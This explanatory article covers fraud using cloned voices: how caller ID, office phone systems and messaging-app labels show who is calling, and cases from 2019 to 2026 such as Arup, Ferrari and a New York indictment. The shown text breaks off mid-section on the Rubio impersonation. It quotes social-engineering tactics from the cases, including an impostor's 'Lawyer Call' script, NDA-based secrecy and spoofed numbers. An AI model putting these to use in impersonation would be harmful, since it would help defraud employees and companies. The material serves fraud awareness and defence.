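# Cloned voices over trusted phones and accounts: fraud, call authentication and endpoint compromise

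## How a call or message shows who it is from

Voice cloning uses software trained on, or prompted with, recordings of a particular person to produce speech that sounds like them. Fraudsters use cloned voices to pose as company directors, officials and relatives, over the phone and in messaging apps. People who receive such a call judge it partly by ear and partly by what they see on the screen, such as a number, a name from their own contact list, a "verified" mark or a chat that goes back years. These on-screen clues are provenance signals, meaning anything a recipient can use to work out where a call or message came from. Some of these signals depend on a check by a phone company, while others show only what the sender typed.

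An endpoint is the phone, office phone system or messaging account at either end of a call or message. A fraudster can fake the number or account details that identify someone's endpoint, or take over the endpoint itself. Checking the number or account carefully may expose a fake, but it won't reveal a takeover, because the number or account is the real one.

Americans reported losing $1.1 billion to phone fraud in 2025, according to official figures collected in *Robocalls* (Altwlkany, Merćep and colleagues, 2026). The median loss was $1,835, higher than for any other contact method. These figures cover all phone fraud, with no separate count for cloned voices.

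### The number on an ordinary phone call

Caller ID is the number, and sometimes the name, that a phone displays for an incoming call. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telephone regulator, describes the history of caller ID in *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009* (2011). The service became possible in the early 1980s, when phone companies began to adopt Signaling System No. 7 (SS7), which carries the instructions for setting up a call on a separate channel from the voice. Early subscribers typically paid a monthly fee and bought a separate device to display the number. In the mid-1990s the FCC required carriers that used SS7 to pass the caller's number to the next carrier on interstate calls.

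How reliably a number identifies the caller depends on the kind of line (Wang, Delavar and colleagues, 2023, *Spoofing Against Spoofing*). On a landline, the local exchange generates the number, because it knows which wire the call came in on. On a mobile network, the switching centre identifies the subscriber from the SIM card. An ordinary customer has little chance of altering either number. With an internet call, the caller's side supplies the number in the message that sets up the call, and the basic protocol has no way to prove it. Once the first phone company lets the number through, the later ones accept it without validation. This allows spoofing, which is making a call or message show a number or name that its sender has no right to use, without controlling the real endpoint.

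The displayed name of a caller is less reliable than the number. In the United States, the name is not normally sent with the call. The recipient's phone company looks up the number in one of several databases and displays the name listed there. The FCC's *Ninth Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking in CG Docket No. 17-59* (2025) records complaints that these databases are inaccurate and open to manipulation.

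The telephone system was built without a way to prove a caller's right to the number. *Secure Telephone Identity Problem Statement and Requirements* (Peterson, Schulzrinne and Tschofenig, 2014), a document of the internet's main standards body, attributes this to the structure of the old industry, in which a few carriers trusted one another to report the origin of calls accurately. That worked while the carriers were easy to identify and the law could punish the ones that misbehaved. Internet calling then let in many companies that were not carriers in the old sense, some of them outside the country whose numbers they were using. According to the FCC's 2011 order, spoofing had once taken special equipment or a fair amount of technical skill, but by then anyone could buy it cheaply as a service. The company delivering the call often had no relationship with the caller, so it could not tell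 whether the number was accurate.

Internet calling gained a field in which carriers could assert a caller's number to one another, but the field copied the old arrangement, in which, Peterson and colleagues write, "all trust is transitive." The recipient's carrier relies on the carrier before it, which relies on the one before that, so the assurance is only as good as the least trustworthy company in the group.

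Even if every carrier were honest, a phone company could not simply block every call whose displayed number differs from the line behind it, because many callers have good reason to show a different number. Doctors call patients from their own mobiles and want the surgery's number to appear. Call centres show the number of the company they work for. Domestic violence shelters may need to hide their own number but still display one, because many phones reject calls without a number. American law therefore forbids false caller ID only when the caller intends to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. A phone company would have to know whether the caller had permission to use the number shown, which is often a private arrangement between two customers of another company.

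American phone companies now sign the caller ID of internet-based calls under standards called STIR/SHAKEN. Signing makes a number harder to fake, but the FCC concedes that it often does not let the person being called "know who is calling".

### Calls from an office phone system

Many organisations run their own exchange, called a private branch exchange (PBX), between their desks and the public network. Calling line identification (CLI) is the industry's term for caller ID. *CLI Guidance* (2026), from the British regulator Ofcom, distinguishes two numbers that a call from a PBX can carry. The Network Number identifies where the call enters the public network, and the Presentation Number is the one the recipient sees. On many calls the two are the same, but an office may want to show its main number, an employee's direct line or a client's number instead.

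The checks on a Presentation Number vary. If the office phone system (PBX) sends an employee's extension, the phone company can confirm that the number falls within the range it assigned to that customer. If a business carries a call across its own private network and releases it into the public one far from where it began, the phone company has nothing to check the number against. It relies on a contract in which the customer promises to send only authentic numbers. Call centres that display different numbers for different clients make a similar promise. Wang and colleagues found that the public exchange usually accepts, without validation, a number that a PBX has changed.

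The extension check can establish that a call carries one of the customer's own numbers, but not who was holding the handset or whether an outsider controlled the exchange. Ofcom accepts that phone companies further along the route cannot at present validate that the number belongs to the caller. It also accepts that nobody can validate the optional display name, and wants companies to suppress the name unless they are confident it is correct. From July 2027, it expects British networks, as a rule, to withhold the number on calls from abroad that show a British mobile number, since that number may be false.

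### Calls and messages in an app

One company runs a messaging app, with no chain of carriers involved. The company can tell which account sent a message, but it generally does not know who is using the account.

WhatsApp and Signal both require a phone number to open an account. On Signal, if the recipient has saved the other person's number, the name above the chat comes from the recipient's own contact list, according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation. Otherwise the recipient sees a profile name that the other person chose. Signal's *Edit my Profile* confirms that two accounts may use the same profile name. Signal also states on its support pages that it "does not verify profile names or identities". After a run of impersonation scams, it added a "Name not verified" warning to the app, as described in Help Net Security's *Signal responds to phishing attacks with new in-app security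 warnings*. Telegram users also set and change their own name and picture, according to Telegram's developer pages.

WhatsApp users who enable a username will no longer show their phone number when they message someone for the first time, according to Meta's *It's Time to Reserve Your WhatsApp Username* (2026). The release began on 7 July 2026 and is going country by country, according to Twilio (2026), a company that connects businesses to WhatsApp. TechCentral.ie notes that the username is separate from the display name on the profile, and that somebody else can claim an old username once its holder changes it. Hiding the number improves privacy, but it also removes a clue for the recipient when a stranger claims to be a colleague on a new phone. A username that the recipient already knew could serve the same purpose.

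Most participants in Microsoft Teams are employees using work accounts, so its labels mark the people who are not. In meetings, outsiders with a trusted relationship to the organiser appear as "External" and other outsiders as "Unverified", according to the University of Oregon's *External and unverified tags in Microsoft Teams* (2024). Microsoft explains that "Email verified" means an outsider has proved control of an email address. Microsoft's *Brand impersonation protection for Teams Calling* (2026) describes an additional feature that warns about suspicious calls from outsiders who have not been in touch before. These measures help against a stranger using a manager's name, but the labels don't distinguish a colleague from a stranger who has logged in to the manager's own account.

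### What a cloned voice needs and produces

Current voice-cloning systems need a short recording of the target and no further training on that person's voice. Researchers call this zero-shot cloning, and *FlowTTS-GRPO* (2026) defines it the same way. The two main forms are text-to-speech, which turns written words into speech in the target's voice, and voice conversion, which changes a speaker's voice into the target's but keeps the words. Voice conversion suits live conversation.

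Neither text-to-speech cloning nor live voice conversion requires unusual hardware any longer. *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026) describes a text-to-speech cloning model that runs in real time on a laptop or smartphone. Its word error rate averaged 6.71%, or about one word in fifteen, across 55 test sets in many languages. *Zero-VC* (2026) reports a live conversion system that needs 0.063 seconds of computing on a server's general-purpose processor for each second of speech, and that converts speech without waiting for what follows. Its built-in delay is shorter than the 40 to 60 milliseconds typical of one common family of earlier systems. Listeners rated the likeness to the target voice at 3.88 on a scale that conventionally runs to five, which is a good match but some way short of perfect.

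*Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models* (2026) shows that a short reference recording is also enough to put a chosen voice into generated video with sound. On 674 test items from 30 speakers, the system came closer to the reference voices than five dedicated cloning systems did. Programs that compare voices produced these scores, which do not establish that a colleague would be fooled.

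A phone call may be an easier test for a clone than these laboratory tests. The traditional network carries only a narrow band of sound, roughly 300 to 3,400 hertz, and mobile networks compress speech heavily, so listeners probably can't hear some of the flaws they might catch in a clean recording. A recorded voice message is easier still, because the clone doesn't have to respond to anyone. But the software supplies only the sound of the voice, so the fraudster has to find out some other way which invoice is due or what the director calls the head of accounts.

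### Four situations

Altwlkany and colleagues warn against confusing a spoofed number with a spoofed voice, since either can occur without the other. For example, a human mimic can call from a stolen phone, and a fraudster can use a cloned voice from an unfamiliar number. What happened to the channel is therefore worth recording separately from what happened to the voice. The table assumes that the speaker is an impostor, by whatever means.

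| Situation | What is false | What is genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofed number | The displayed number and the speaker | The number exists and may well be the real person's, but the call did not come from it |
| Look-alike account | The name or picture, and the speaker | The account exists, but the impostor opened it |
| Hijacked account | The speaker | The account, with its number, contacts and usually its chat history |
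| Compromised phone or phone system | The speaker | The device or system, the line and the number |

With a hijacked account or a compromised phone, the channel is authentic and only the speaker is false.

Spoofed calls, look-alike accounts and hijacked accounts differ in who receives a reply. Someone who hangs up on a spoofed call and rings the displayed number reaches its real owner, who knows nothing about the call. Wang and colleagues base an automatic caller ID check on this habit of calling back. They assume that the attacker cannot intercept calls, and they exclude cases such as a SIM swap, in which a fraudster gets a victim's number moved to another SIM card. A reply to a look-alike account goes to the impostor, but the chat is new and separate from the recipient's saved contact. A reply to a hijacked account may also reach the impostor, but in the two people's existing chat.

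A scammer can use a look-alike account to get into a real one. Signal describes scammers who set up profiles with names like "Signal Support" and then ask the victim to share a verification code or link a new device. If the victim complies, the scammer may gain access to the victim's account and messages, including some private information that a cloned voice alone doesn't provide.

Most of the engineering effort in telephony has understandably gone into preventing number spoofing. Peterson, in *Secure Telephone Identity Threat Model*, names the ability to impersonate a calling number as the primary enabler of automated scam calls and voice phishing. Defences against spoofing do little when the call really does come from the number shown. For example, a phone company could correctly vouch for the number on a call from a compromised office exchange.

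### Three questions

Suppose an accounts clerk gets a call that shows the finance director's mobile number. The caller sounds like the director and asks for a transfer before noon. The clerk has to find out three things that are easy to confuse: whether the call really comes from the director's number, whether the caller is the director, and whether the director, knowing the facts, wants this money to go to this account.

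Signal's help page is inconsistent about what a safety number proves. The app gives each one-to-one chat a safety number, which the two people can compare to check that nobody is intercepting their messages. Signal's *What is a safety number?* says that this "does not verify anyone's identity", but later says that if the numbers match, users can be sure they are communicating with "the right person". The first statement is more accurate. A match shows that the encrypted chat runs between the expected devices, but someone else may have picked up one of them. Comparing the codes in person, as Signal recommends, also confirms who has the device, but only at the time of the comparison.

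The voice used to give the clerk decent evidence of who was speaking, but cloning has made that evidence much weaker. It was never evidence that the payment instructions were legitimate. The real director might call to pass on new bank details from a forged email, and the payment would then go to a thief even though the number and the voice were both genuine.

An FCC leaflet on spoofing, archived in 2012, told people who were asked for personal details to hang up and ring the number on their account statement to find out whether the organisation "actually needs the requested information". They would then be asking the organisation over a route the caller did not choose. This works only if the printed number still reaches the organisation and the person who answers is in a position to know.

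## Payments obtained with cloned executives' voices, 2019 to 2026

In CEO fraud, a fraudster poses as a senior executive to trick an employee into making a payment. Fraudsters long did this mainly by email. A phone call in the executive's voice makes the same request much harder to doubt.

Four cases have drawn the most attention. Nobody has published a recording of the fraudulent calls from any of them, so the public record consists of statements by an insurer, investigators, prosecutors and one victim company.

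### A British energy company, 2019

In March 2019 the chief executive of a British energy company took a call from a man he believed to be the head of its German parent company. The caller wanted €220,000 (about $243,000) sent to a Hungarian supplier within the hour. The British executive recognised the slight German accent and the melody of the voice, and he paid. Catherine Stupp first reported the case in the *Wall Street Journal* that August. Her source was Rüdiger Kirsch, a fraud expert at the insurer Euler Hermes, who named neither company.

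The fraudsters rang three times. On the second call, the impostor claimed the parent company had already sent the money back. On the third, later the same day, he asked for another payment. By then the executive had noticed that the reimbursement hadn't arrived and that this call came from an Austrian number, and he refused. According to Drew Harwell's report in the *Washington Post*, the executive rang his real superior, and the impostor tried to reach him during that call. The first payment had meanwhile moved from Hungary to Mexico and other places. Euler Hermes paid the claim in full.

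The executive detected the fraud from an unexpected phone number and a promised payment that he could check, apparently not from the voice. Public accounts don't record which number he saw on the first call. The fraudsters may have spoofed a German number at first and later stopped, or he may not have looked closely until he had another reason to worry. Nothing suggests that they controlled his superior's real phone.

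The theft is well attested, but the evidence that software produced the voice is thin. Kirsch, who had not heard the calls himself, believed the fraudsters had used a commercial voice-generating program. He tried one such product on his own voice and thought the result sounded real, which made his theory plausible but could not confirm it. The executive knew his superior's voice well, which favours cloning, but he heard it over a phone line and expected the caller to be his superior, so a talented mimic might have fooled him too. Holding a live conversation in a cloned voice was also much harder in 2019 than it is now. The insurer presumably had to establish that the company had lost the money to fraud, but not how the fraudster had produced the voice.

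### The $35 million transfer of 2020

The next case came to light in October 2021, when Thomas Brewster of *Forbes* reported on a request made to a federal court in Washington on behalf of the United Arab Emirates. Emirati investigators were tracing stolen money and wanted records from an American bank where accounts had received about $400,000 of it.

According to that request, a company's branch manager took a phone call on 15 January 2020 from someone who sounded like the company's director. He also received emails that he believed the director had sent. He was told in both the call and the emails that the company was about to buy another business and that a lawyer would coordinate the purchase. The lawyer then sent him emails and a letter in which the director appeared to authorise the lawyer to act. When the lawyer asked for $35 million, the manager sent it to several accounts. The Emirati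 authorities believed that at least 17 people had taken part.

Early reports described the victim as a bank manager, and many later accounts still call the case a bank heist. *Forbes* has since changed its description to the branch manager of a Japanese company in Hong Kong. The court papers refer only to a "Victim Company".

Emirati investigators concluded that the fraudsters had used "deep voice" technology to simulate the director's voice. The American court papers repeat this conclusion without explaining how the investigators reached it. They may have had good evidence, such as a confession or a seized computer, but none of it is public. The court was deciding whether to help obtain bank records, so it had no reason to test the claim about the voice.

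The papers also don't record what number the manager saw, how the company discovered the fraud, or whether the director's emails came from his real account or a look-alike address. A careful reader could in principle have spotted a look-alike address, but if the fraudsters had broken into the director's mailbox, the manager could have replied to his real address and received a reassuring answer from them.

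The sum was more than 140 times that of the 2019 case, and the preparation was more elaborate. The fraudsters had used only a voice and a story about a supplier to deceive the British executive, but for the branch manager they added emails, a signed letter and a lawyer familiar with the deal.

### Arup's video meeting, 2024

Arup, a British engineering group, lost HK$200 million (about $25 million) to fraud through its Hong Kong office in early 2024. Hong Kong police described the case that February without naming the victim. Arup identified itself in May and confirmed that the fraudsters had used fake voices and images.

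A finance employee first received a message, supposedly from the group's chief financial officer in Britain, about a confidential transaction. The employee suspected phishing, but then joined a video conference by invitation and saw and heard what appeared to be the chief financial officer and several colleagues. Convinced, the employee made 15 transfers to five Hong Kong bank accounts, and learned of the fraud about a week later after checking with head office.

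Police investigators believed that the fraudsters had prepared the video in advance from publicly available footage of the real people, although many retellings describe a group of live deepfakes talking with the victim. According to the police, the fraudsters asked the employee for a self-introduction, gave instructions without holding a real conversation, and ended the meeting abruptly. They then continued by instant message, email and one-to-one calls. A recording cannot answer an unexpected question, so it works well in a short meeting where only the senior people talk, which an employee might not find strange.

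Arup has said that the fraudsters did not compromise its systems. If so, they did not need the chief financial officer's real account. They showed the employee a familiar name and face on a channel they had set up themselves, so the case is closer to the use of a look-alike account than of a hijacked one.

The evidence of synthetic media is stronger here than in the two earlier cases, because the police and the victim company both said publicly that it was used. But neither has published a technical analysis, and the public can't tell how much of the deception depended on the voices and how much on the faces.

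### The New York indictment

On 5 November 2026 federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment accusing Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit of working with others to steal more than $129 million by imitating chief executives and lawyers. The alleged fraud ran from July 2024 to February 2026, according to ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026). No court has tested the allegations, and the defendants are presumed innocent.

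The group targeted thousands of companies around the world, according to ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026), an Associated Press report. It allegedly looked for people in accounting who could approve a large transfer. The group then allegedly emailed them in the chief executive's name to ask for help with a confidential transaction, and followed up with a phone or video call in which it used AI to imitate the chief executive's voice and sometimes face.

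*Three men charged in $130M AI impersonation scheme* (Li, 2026) describes a second stage, in which the false chief executive told the employee to contact lawyers at a major international firm who were supposedly working on the same deal. Members of the group also played the lawyers, and one of them eventually told the employee where to wire the money.

#### The first message

One email in the indictment, sent to an employee at a large New York investment bank on 8 October 2024, appeared to come from the bank's chief executive. *Deepfakes Don’t Wire Money*, Brinsa's blog post on the case, quotes its opening line: "We need to loop you into a deal we’ve been working on." The email had a non-disclosure agreement attached and named an outside lawyer whom the employee should call to arrange a compliance call for later that day.

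The email arrived through an electronic signature service. *Fake CEOs, stolen millions* (Edelson, 2026) gives DocuSign as an example of the platforms the group allegedly used this way. Companies routinely sign contracts through these services, so a request to sign a confidentiality agreement looks like ordinary business. The service can send a genuine notice even when the requester has given a false name, so an employee who confirmed that the email came from the service would not have verified who was asking for the signature.

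Before the call began, the agreement had also given the employee a reason to keep quiet. Someone who has just signed a promise not to discuss a deal will hesitate to ask a colleague whether the deal exists.

#### The lawyer

According to Brinsa, the group generally used the names of real lawyers, often from the world's 50 biggest firms. Anyone who looked up a name would probably have found an accurate photograph, biography and list of past deals, but these would not have shown whether the caller was that lawyer.

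Prosecutors say that Soall mainly played lawyers from the United Kingdom and kept a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call". In one passage, the lawyer says that "confidentiality is a greater priority" because the company being acquired is publicly listed, and mentions insider trading. The excuse is clever because secrecy before a takeover is a real legal concern. If the employee wonders whether any colleagues know about the deal, the lawyer is to answer, in Brinsa's quotation, "XYZ said you’d probably ask if anyone else had been NDA’d", where XYZ stands for the chief executive, and to say that nobody else has signed yet.

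With that line, the lawyer suggests that the boss has already foreseen a natural precaution and dealt with it. He also seems to have spoken to the chief executive. An employee who then went to a colleague would be defying both of them.

Reports leave it unclear whether the group also cloned the lawyers' voices. Greig (2026), in *CEO-spoofing scammers indicted for using AI*, writes that the men used AI to look and sound like the lawyers. The Associated Press report also opens with the accusation that they used AI to impersonate both executives and attorneys, but its account of the calls mentions AI only for the chief executive and describes Soall using his script to seem like a real attorney. The difference may come from loose wording in the official documents, but it matters for understanding why the group used AI. An impostor playing the chief executive needs the right voice because the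 employee has probably heard it, if only at a company meeting. The employee has probably never heard of the outside lawyer, so a stranger with a suitable accent and some legal vocabulary could play that part and talk freely, without any software between him and the victim.

#### The transfer that the bank stopped

The employee at the New York investment bank believed the story and authorised a transfer of about $2.85 million. The bank's operations department stopped it, at the last moment according to Edelson. According to Brinsa, the indictment covers the intervention in half a sentence, without explaining it.

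The department may have noticed that the receiving account was new or that the sum was unusual for that employee, or someone may have rung the chief executive's office. Each possibility suggests a different lesson for other companies, so without knowing which occurred, the episode isn't evidence for any particular payment rule. It does show that the fraud could fully deceive its target and still fail, because the payment had to get past people who had not heard the voice.

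About a month later, a bank in Rhode Island lost nearly $2.7 million to the same approach, prosecutors say.

#### The money

ABC News lists six victims by location and industry, with the sums that prosecutors attribute to each.

| Victim | Alleged loss |
|---|---|
| Financial technology company, United Kingdom | $11,578,474 |
| Pet food company, Florida | $5,242,747 |
| Hospital system, Missouri | $4,829,580 |
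| Mutual fund company, Massachusetts | $4,639,918 |
| Hospital system, California | $2,968,497 |
| Bank, Rhode Island | $2,684,580 |

The six sums come to about $31.9 million, as Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026) notes in its summary of the Justice Department's announcement. That is a quarter of the alleged total, and prosecutors have not publicly itemised the other $97 million or so.

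The six losses average about $5.3 million. If the remaining thefts were of similar size, there would be about 18 more victims, or 24 in all. With thousands of targets, the success rate would then be about one in a hundred at most. This estimate is rough, because prosecutors may have listed unusually large or well-documented losses, and if the other thefts were smaller and more numerous, the rate would be higher. Still, the fraud can be very profitable even if nearly every attempt fails, because a single success can bring in millions.

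The money allegedly went to accounts in nine countries (Austria, Greece, Portugal, Slovakia, Spain, China, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United States). The group then converted it into cryptocurrency and divided it up. Prosecutors say that Hazan and Sheetrit handled the laundering, and quote Hazan boasting that he had been in the business since 1994 and had laundered more than $400 million in the previous three years. (Greig spreads the $400 million over the whole period since 1994, but Edelson and Bot Mutiny give the shorter one.) The $400 million is more than three times the alleged proceeds of this fraud, so if he said it, he was either exaggerating or also working for other people.

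#### The evidence about the voices

Prosecutors have accused the defendants of using AI to imitate voices but have not yet shown publicly how they know. According to Bot Mutiny, the Justice Department's announcement does not name any software or explain how the imitation worked. The announcement also uses the odd term "super intelligence" for the technology. Brinsa reports that the indictment refers to artificial intelligence, and nothing in the case requires more than the voice-cloning systems now widely available.

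An indictment contains accusations, and prosecutors often keep much of their evidence for trial. Recordings, messages between the defendants or files on a seized computer could settle the question. For now, the claim has less weight than a tested finding but more than Kirsch's inference in 2019, because it comes from a criminal investigation and the prosecutors will have to defend it in court if the case goes to trial.

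The published reports describe phone and video calls but don't give the numbers or account names the employees saw, and they mention no spoofed caller ID, hijacked account or compromised phone. The group may have used some of these methods, but it may equally have found that employees don't check the number closely when an email has just told them to expect a call from the chief executive.

#### Where the case stands

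Police in Spain arrested Soall on 17 June 2026 and Hazan on 5 August, and Sheetrit was arrested in the United Kingdom on 7 September. Each man faces seven counts, including wire fraud, money laundering and aggravated identity theft. Greig puts the combined maximum at 104 years in prison, which matches the sum of the separate maximums that Bot Mutiny lists, though courts rarely impose such totals.

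US requests to extradite all three were still pending in early November. Lawyers for Soall and Sheetrit did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, which could not establish whether Hazan had a lawyer. The Justice Department has not said whether anyone has recovered any of the money. Reports up to 9 November mention no plea and no court appearance in New York.

### A Swiss businessman, and the FBI's figures

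In January 2026, police in the Swiss canton of Schwyz reported that a businessman had sent several million francs to an account in Asia after speaking by phone with someone who sounded like a business partner he knew. The police attributed the voice to AI manipulation but published no technical evidence and did not say what number his phone had displayed. The impostor posed as an outside partner, so a company that checks only for impersonation of its own executives could miss this kind of fraud.

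A handful of large cases can't show how common such fraud is, but public reports of online crime to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center give some sense of scale. For 2025, the center counted more than 22,000 complaints that involved AI, with reported losses of about $893 million. That was about 4% of the nearly $21 billion in losses reported across all complaints. Investment fraud accounted for most of the AI-related losses, while executive impersonation and all other schemes together accounted for well under half.

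The $129 million alleged in New York is about a seventh of that AI-related total. The comparison is rough, because the alleged fraud ran from 2024 into 2026 and at least one victim was British. Still, it suggests that one organised group could noticeably shift the national figures, if the prosecutors are right.

The FBI's count could be too high or too low. It depends on people reporting the crime and mentioning AI. A company will not appear among the AI cases if it keeps quiet or believes a human mimic fooled its accountant. Other people may blame AI for what was a good human imitation over a bad line. Loss figures also miss most failed attempts, including several that targeted executives of well-known companies.

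The FBI sorts losses by type of crime, such as investment fraud or business email compromise, and its AI totals don't distinguish between spoofed numbers, look-alike accounts and hijacked accounts. The figures therefore don't show how often a cloned voice comes from a number or account that really belongs to the person imitated.

### The second impostor as false confirmation

In the larger frauds, the employees must have felt that several people had confirmed the request. The branch manager in 2020 heard from a director and then a lawyer. The Arup employee doubted a message and then saw several colleagues in a meeting. The employees in the New York case allegedly received an email, a call from the chief executive and advice from outside counsel.

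This confirmation was worthless because the caller chose the lawyer who gave it. The lawyer would almost certainly confirm the deal whether the caller was the real chief executive or an impostor using an accomplice as the lawyer. An employee who thought these two possibilities equally likely before speaking to the lawyer should therefore still think so afterwards.

Now suppose she finds the law firm's number herself and asks for the same lawyer. If the deal is false, the real lawyer will almost always say he has never heard of it. Say the check would mistakenly confirm one false deal in twenty, perhaps because a receptionist misunderstood the question, and would confirm every real deal. A confirmation would then raise the odds that the deal is real from even to 20 to 1. The two conversations might sound identical to her, but this one is better evidence because she found the number herself.

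Likewise, a call may not independently confirm an email, because the same fraudster can be behind both. The email also makes the cloned voice more convincing by telling the employee whom to expect. In the Arup case, the employee relied on a video meeting to check a suspicious message, but the people who sent the message had also staged the meeting.

Secrecy keeps the employee from telling others about the request. Most people would mention an odd request from their boss to someone, and almost anyone they told would be outside the fraudsters' control. The non-disclosure agreement and the statement that nobody else had signed allegedly served to prevent that conversation. The British executive in 2019 was under no such agreement, and he discovered the fraud when he eventually called his real superior, while the impostor was still trying to get through.

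## Executives and officials imitated without control of their accounts

An impostor who can imitate a person's voice but doesn't control that person's phone or account has to use another one. The recipient then sees an unfamiliar number, a new account with the real person's photograph or, if the impostor spoofs the caller ID, a number that looks right. Since 2024, several companies and governments have described such attempts, and some have reported what the recipient saw and what raised doubts.

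### Ferrari

*Ferrari exec foils deepfake attempt by asking the scammer a question* (Lepido, 2024) describes WhatsApp messages that a Ferrari executive received in July 2024, which seemed to come from the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. They did not come from Vigna's usual business number, and the profile picture was also new, though it showed Vigna in front of the company's logo. The sender mentioned a big acquisition, told the executive to expect a non-disclosure agreement from a lawyer, and claimed that the market regulator and the Milan stock exchange already knew. The employees in the New York case allegedly received much the same pitch.

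The executive then received a phone call in a convincing imitation of Vigna's southern Italian accent. The caller said he was using a different number because the matter was confidential. He said the deal might run into problems connected with China and he needed the executive to arrange a currency hedge, a transaction that protects against changes in exchange rates. The executive became suspicious and began to notice a slight mechanical quality in the voice. When he said he needed to identify the caller and asked for the title of a book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, the call ended abruptly.

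Bloomberg's reporter saw the messages, but the account of the call comes from unnamed people familiar with it. Ferrari declined to comment. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Ferrari Hit the Brakes on a Deepfake CEO* also describes the number as unfamiliar.

The executive could see from the first message that the number wasn't Vigna's usual one, but he still took the call. The impostor had to offer an excuse for the number, and the executive began to have doubts around the time he heard it. The impostor then couldn't name the book Vigna had recommended, which confirmed the fraud. If Vigna had recommended it in a WhatsApp message, someone in control of his account could have looked it up, but reports don't say how he recommended it.

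### LastPass and WPP

On 10 April 2024 an employee of LastPass, which makes a password manager, received a series of WhatsApp calls and texts and at least one voicemail from someone posing as the chief executive, Karim Toubba. The employee ignored them and told the security team. Kosak (2024), in *Attempted Audio Deepfake Call Targets LastPass Employee*, gave the company's account the same day and named two clues: the contact came outside the company's normal channels, and the sender pressed for a quick response.

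IT Brew's *How LastPass preps for the next audio deepfaker* (2025) reported a third clue a year later. Toubba had listened to the recording and thought it sounded only "faintly" like him, and he said the employee, who worked in sales, could tell as well. It isn't clear that any one of the three clues would have been enough to stop the attempt, and a better clone would have left the employee with only the strange channel and the urgent request.

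LastPass responded with a policy that defines its official communication channels and with login controls to protect them. The policy needs the controls because once employees learn to trust only the official channels, an impostor who gets into one is more believable than before.

A more elaborate attempt, on the advertising group WPP, became public in May 2024. Fraudsters opened a WhatsApp account with a photograph of the chief executive, Mark Read, and used it to arrange a Microsoft Teams meeting with the head of one of the group's agencies. They wanted the agency head to set up a new business so they could extract money and personal details.

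Accounts differ on whose voice the fraudsters cloned. Lepido says they imitated Read on the call. TechRadar's *Top WPP advertising executive hit by scammers using voice cloning attack*, which draws on the *Financial Times*, reports that they cloned another senior executive's voice and showed YouTube footage of that person. Meanwhile, the false Read stayed off camera and typed in the chat. Campaign Asia's *WPP chief exec Mark Read targeted by deepfake scammers* also reports that the fraudsters impersonated Read in the chat window.

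WPP confirmed the incident and credited the vigilance of its staff, including the executive involved, but didn't say what that executive noticed. Read's warning to colleagues was about the account, not the voice: "Just because the account has my photo doesn't mean it's me." Microsoft Teams may have labelled the impostors as outsiders, but neither report mentions a label.

### The false Italian defence minister

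In early February 2025, some of the richest people in Italy received calls from a man who claimed to be the defence minister, Guido Crosetto, or from people who claimed to work for him. The callers asked for about €1 million to free Italian journalists who they said had been kidnapped in the Middle East. The journalists did not exist, but only weeks earlier the Italian government had secured the release of a real one, Cecilia Sala, from a prison in Tehran.

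The targets included Giorgio Armani, Prada co-founder Patrizio Bertelli and former Inter Milan owner Massimo Moratti, according to *Scammers clone Italian defence minister's voice with AI in ransom scheme* (D'Alessandro, 2025). The false Crosetto said that the ministry couldn't pay but that the Bank of Italy would refund the money, according to *Italian tycoons attacked by fake defence minister in alleged AI scam* (AI Incident Database, 2025), a repost of a news report. The Bank of Italy then publicly warned that fraudsters were misusing its name and logo.

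This case differs from Ferrari's in what the phone displayed. The fraudsters used many "cloned" numbers, including one with a Rome prefix that was consistent with the ministry's own, according to L'Unione Sarda's *The scam in the name of Crosetto*. According to the AI Incident Database, investigators said the calls appeared to come from numbers belonging to the minister's staff. "Cloned" most likely means spoofed here, since neither report describes anyone taking over a ministry phone. The targets' own statements about what their screens showed are not public, so it is unclear who saw which number.

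One call went to Menarini, a drug company whose owners were among the targets. The caller introduced himself as Giovanni Montalbano, said that the minister was at NATO's offices and gave a foreign number for further contact, according to VelvetNews' *La truffa agli imprenditori* (2025). Using that number kept replies from reaching the ministry, and the supposed trip made a foreign number seem reasonable. The assistant who took the call was suspicious, warned the owners and later reported the incident to the minister's real office. Lucia Aleotti, one of the owners, said that talk of national security, urgency and mystery should put people on their guard.

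The Menarini assistant apparently never heard the minister's voice, only Montalbano's. Investigators interviewed people who had spoken to the false minister, a false general or other supposed staff, according to Espansione TV's *Truffa del falso Crosetto sentiti imprenditori e staff* (2025). Some businesspeople refused to pay before hearing the clone, so the number who refused is a poor measure of how well it worked.

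Moratti did pay, in two transfers of just over €470,000 each, according to L'Unione Sarda's *Fraud in the name of Minister Crosetto*. "It all seemed absolutely true," he said afterwards. The fraudsters kept ringing him even after he had gone to the police. They asked for another million, according to investigative sources cited in ANSA's *Crosetto fraud suspect has grave criminal record history* (2025). Milan prosecutors traced the money to a Dutch bank account and blocked it the following week. ANSA mentions two suspects with accounts in the Netherlands. *Italian businessman loses €1m to scammers using AI-generated voice*, in The News International, also reports that police found and froze the funds. Moratti was the only confirmed victim at that point, according to LaPresse's *Milan Crosetto scam Moratti's money found in Dutch account* (2025).

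Crosetto learned of the scheme from people who contacted him directly. A businessman friend called to ask why the minister's secretary had wanted his mobile number, and Crosetto's staff confirmed that none of them had called. Then an entrepreneur Crosetto didn't know told him about a large transfer he had made after talking to a man he took for the minister, and by then the money was gone.

A defence ministry official said the fraudsters had reproduced the minister's voice, but D'Alessandro notes that it was unclear whether they played recordings or altered a speaker's voice live. The Italian fraudsters may have needed the imitated voice less than the headlines implied, because the approach is older than usable voice cloning. About a decade earlier, a group posing as the French defence minister Jean-Yves Le Drian asked wealthy people for secret ransom money and collected $85 million, according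 to the AI Incident Database.

### Marco Rubio on Signal

In mid-June 2025 someone opened a Signal account with the display name "marco.rubio@state.gov" and used it to pose as the US secretary of state. According to a State Department cable of 3 July, the impostor contacted at least five people: three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress. CBS News reported in *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows* that the impostor left voicemails on Signal for at least two of them and texted another person an invitation to talk on the app.

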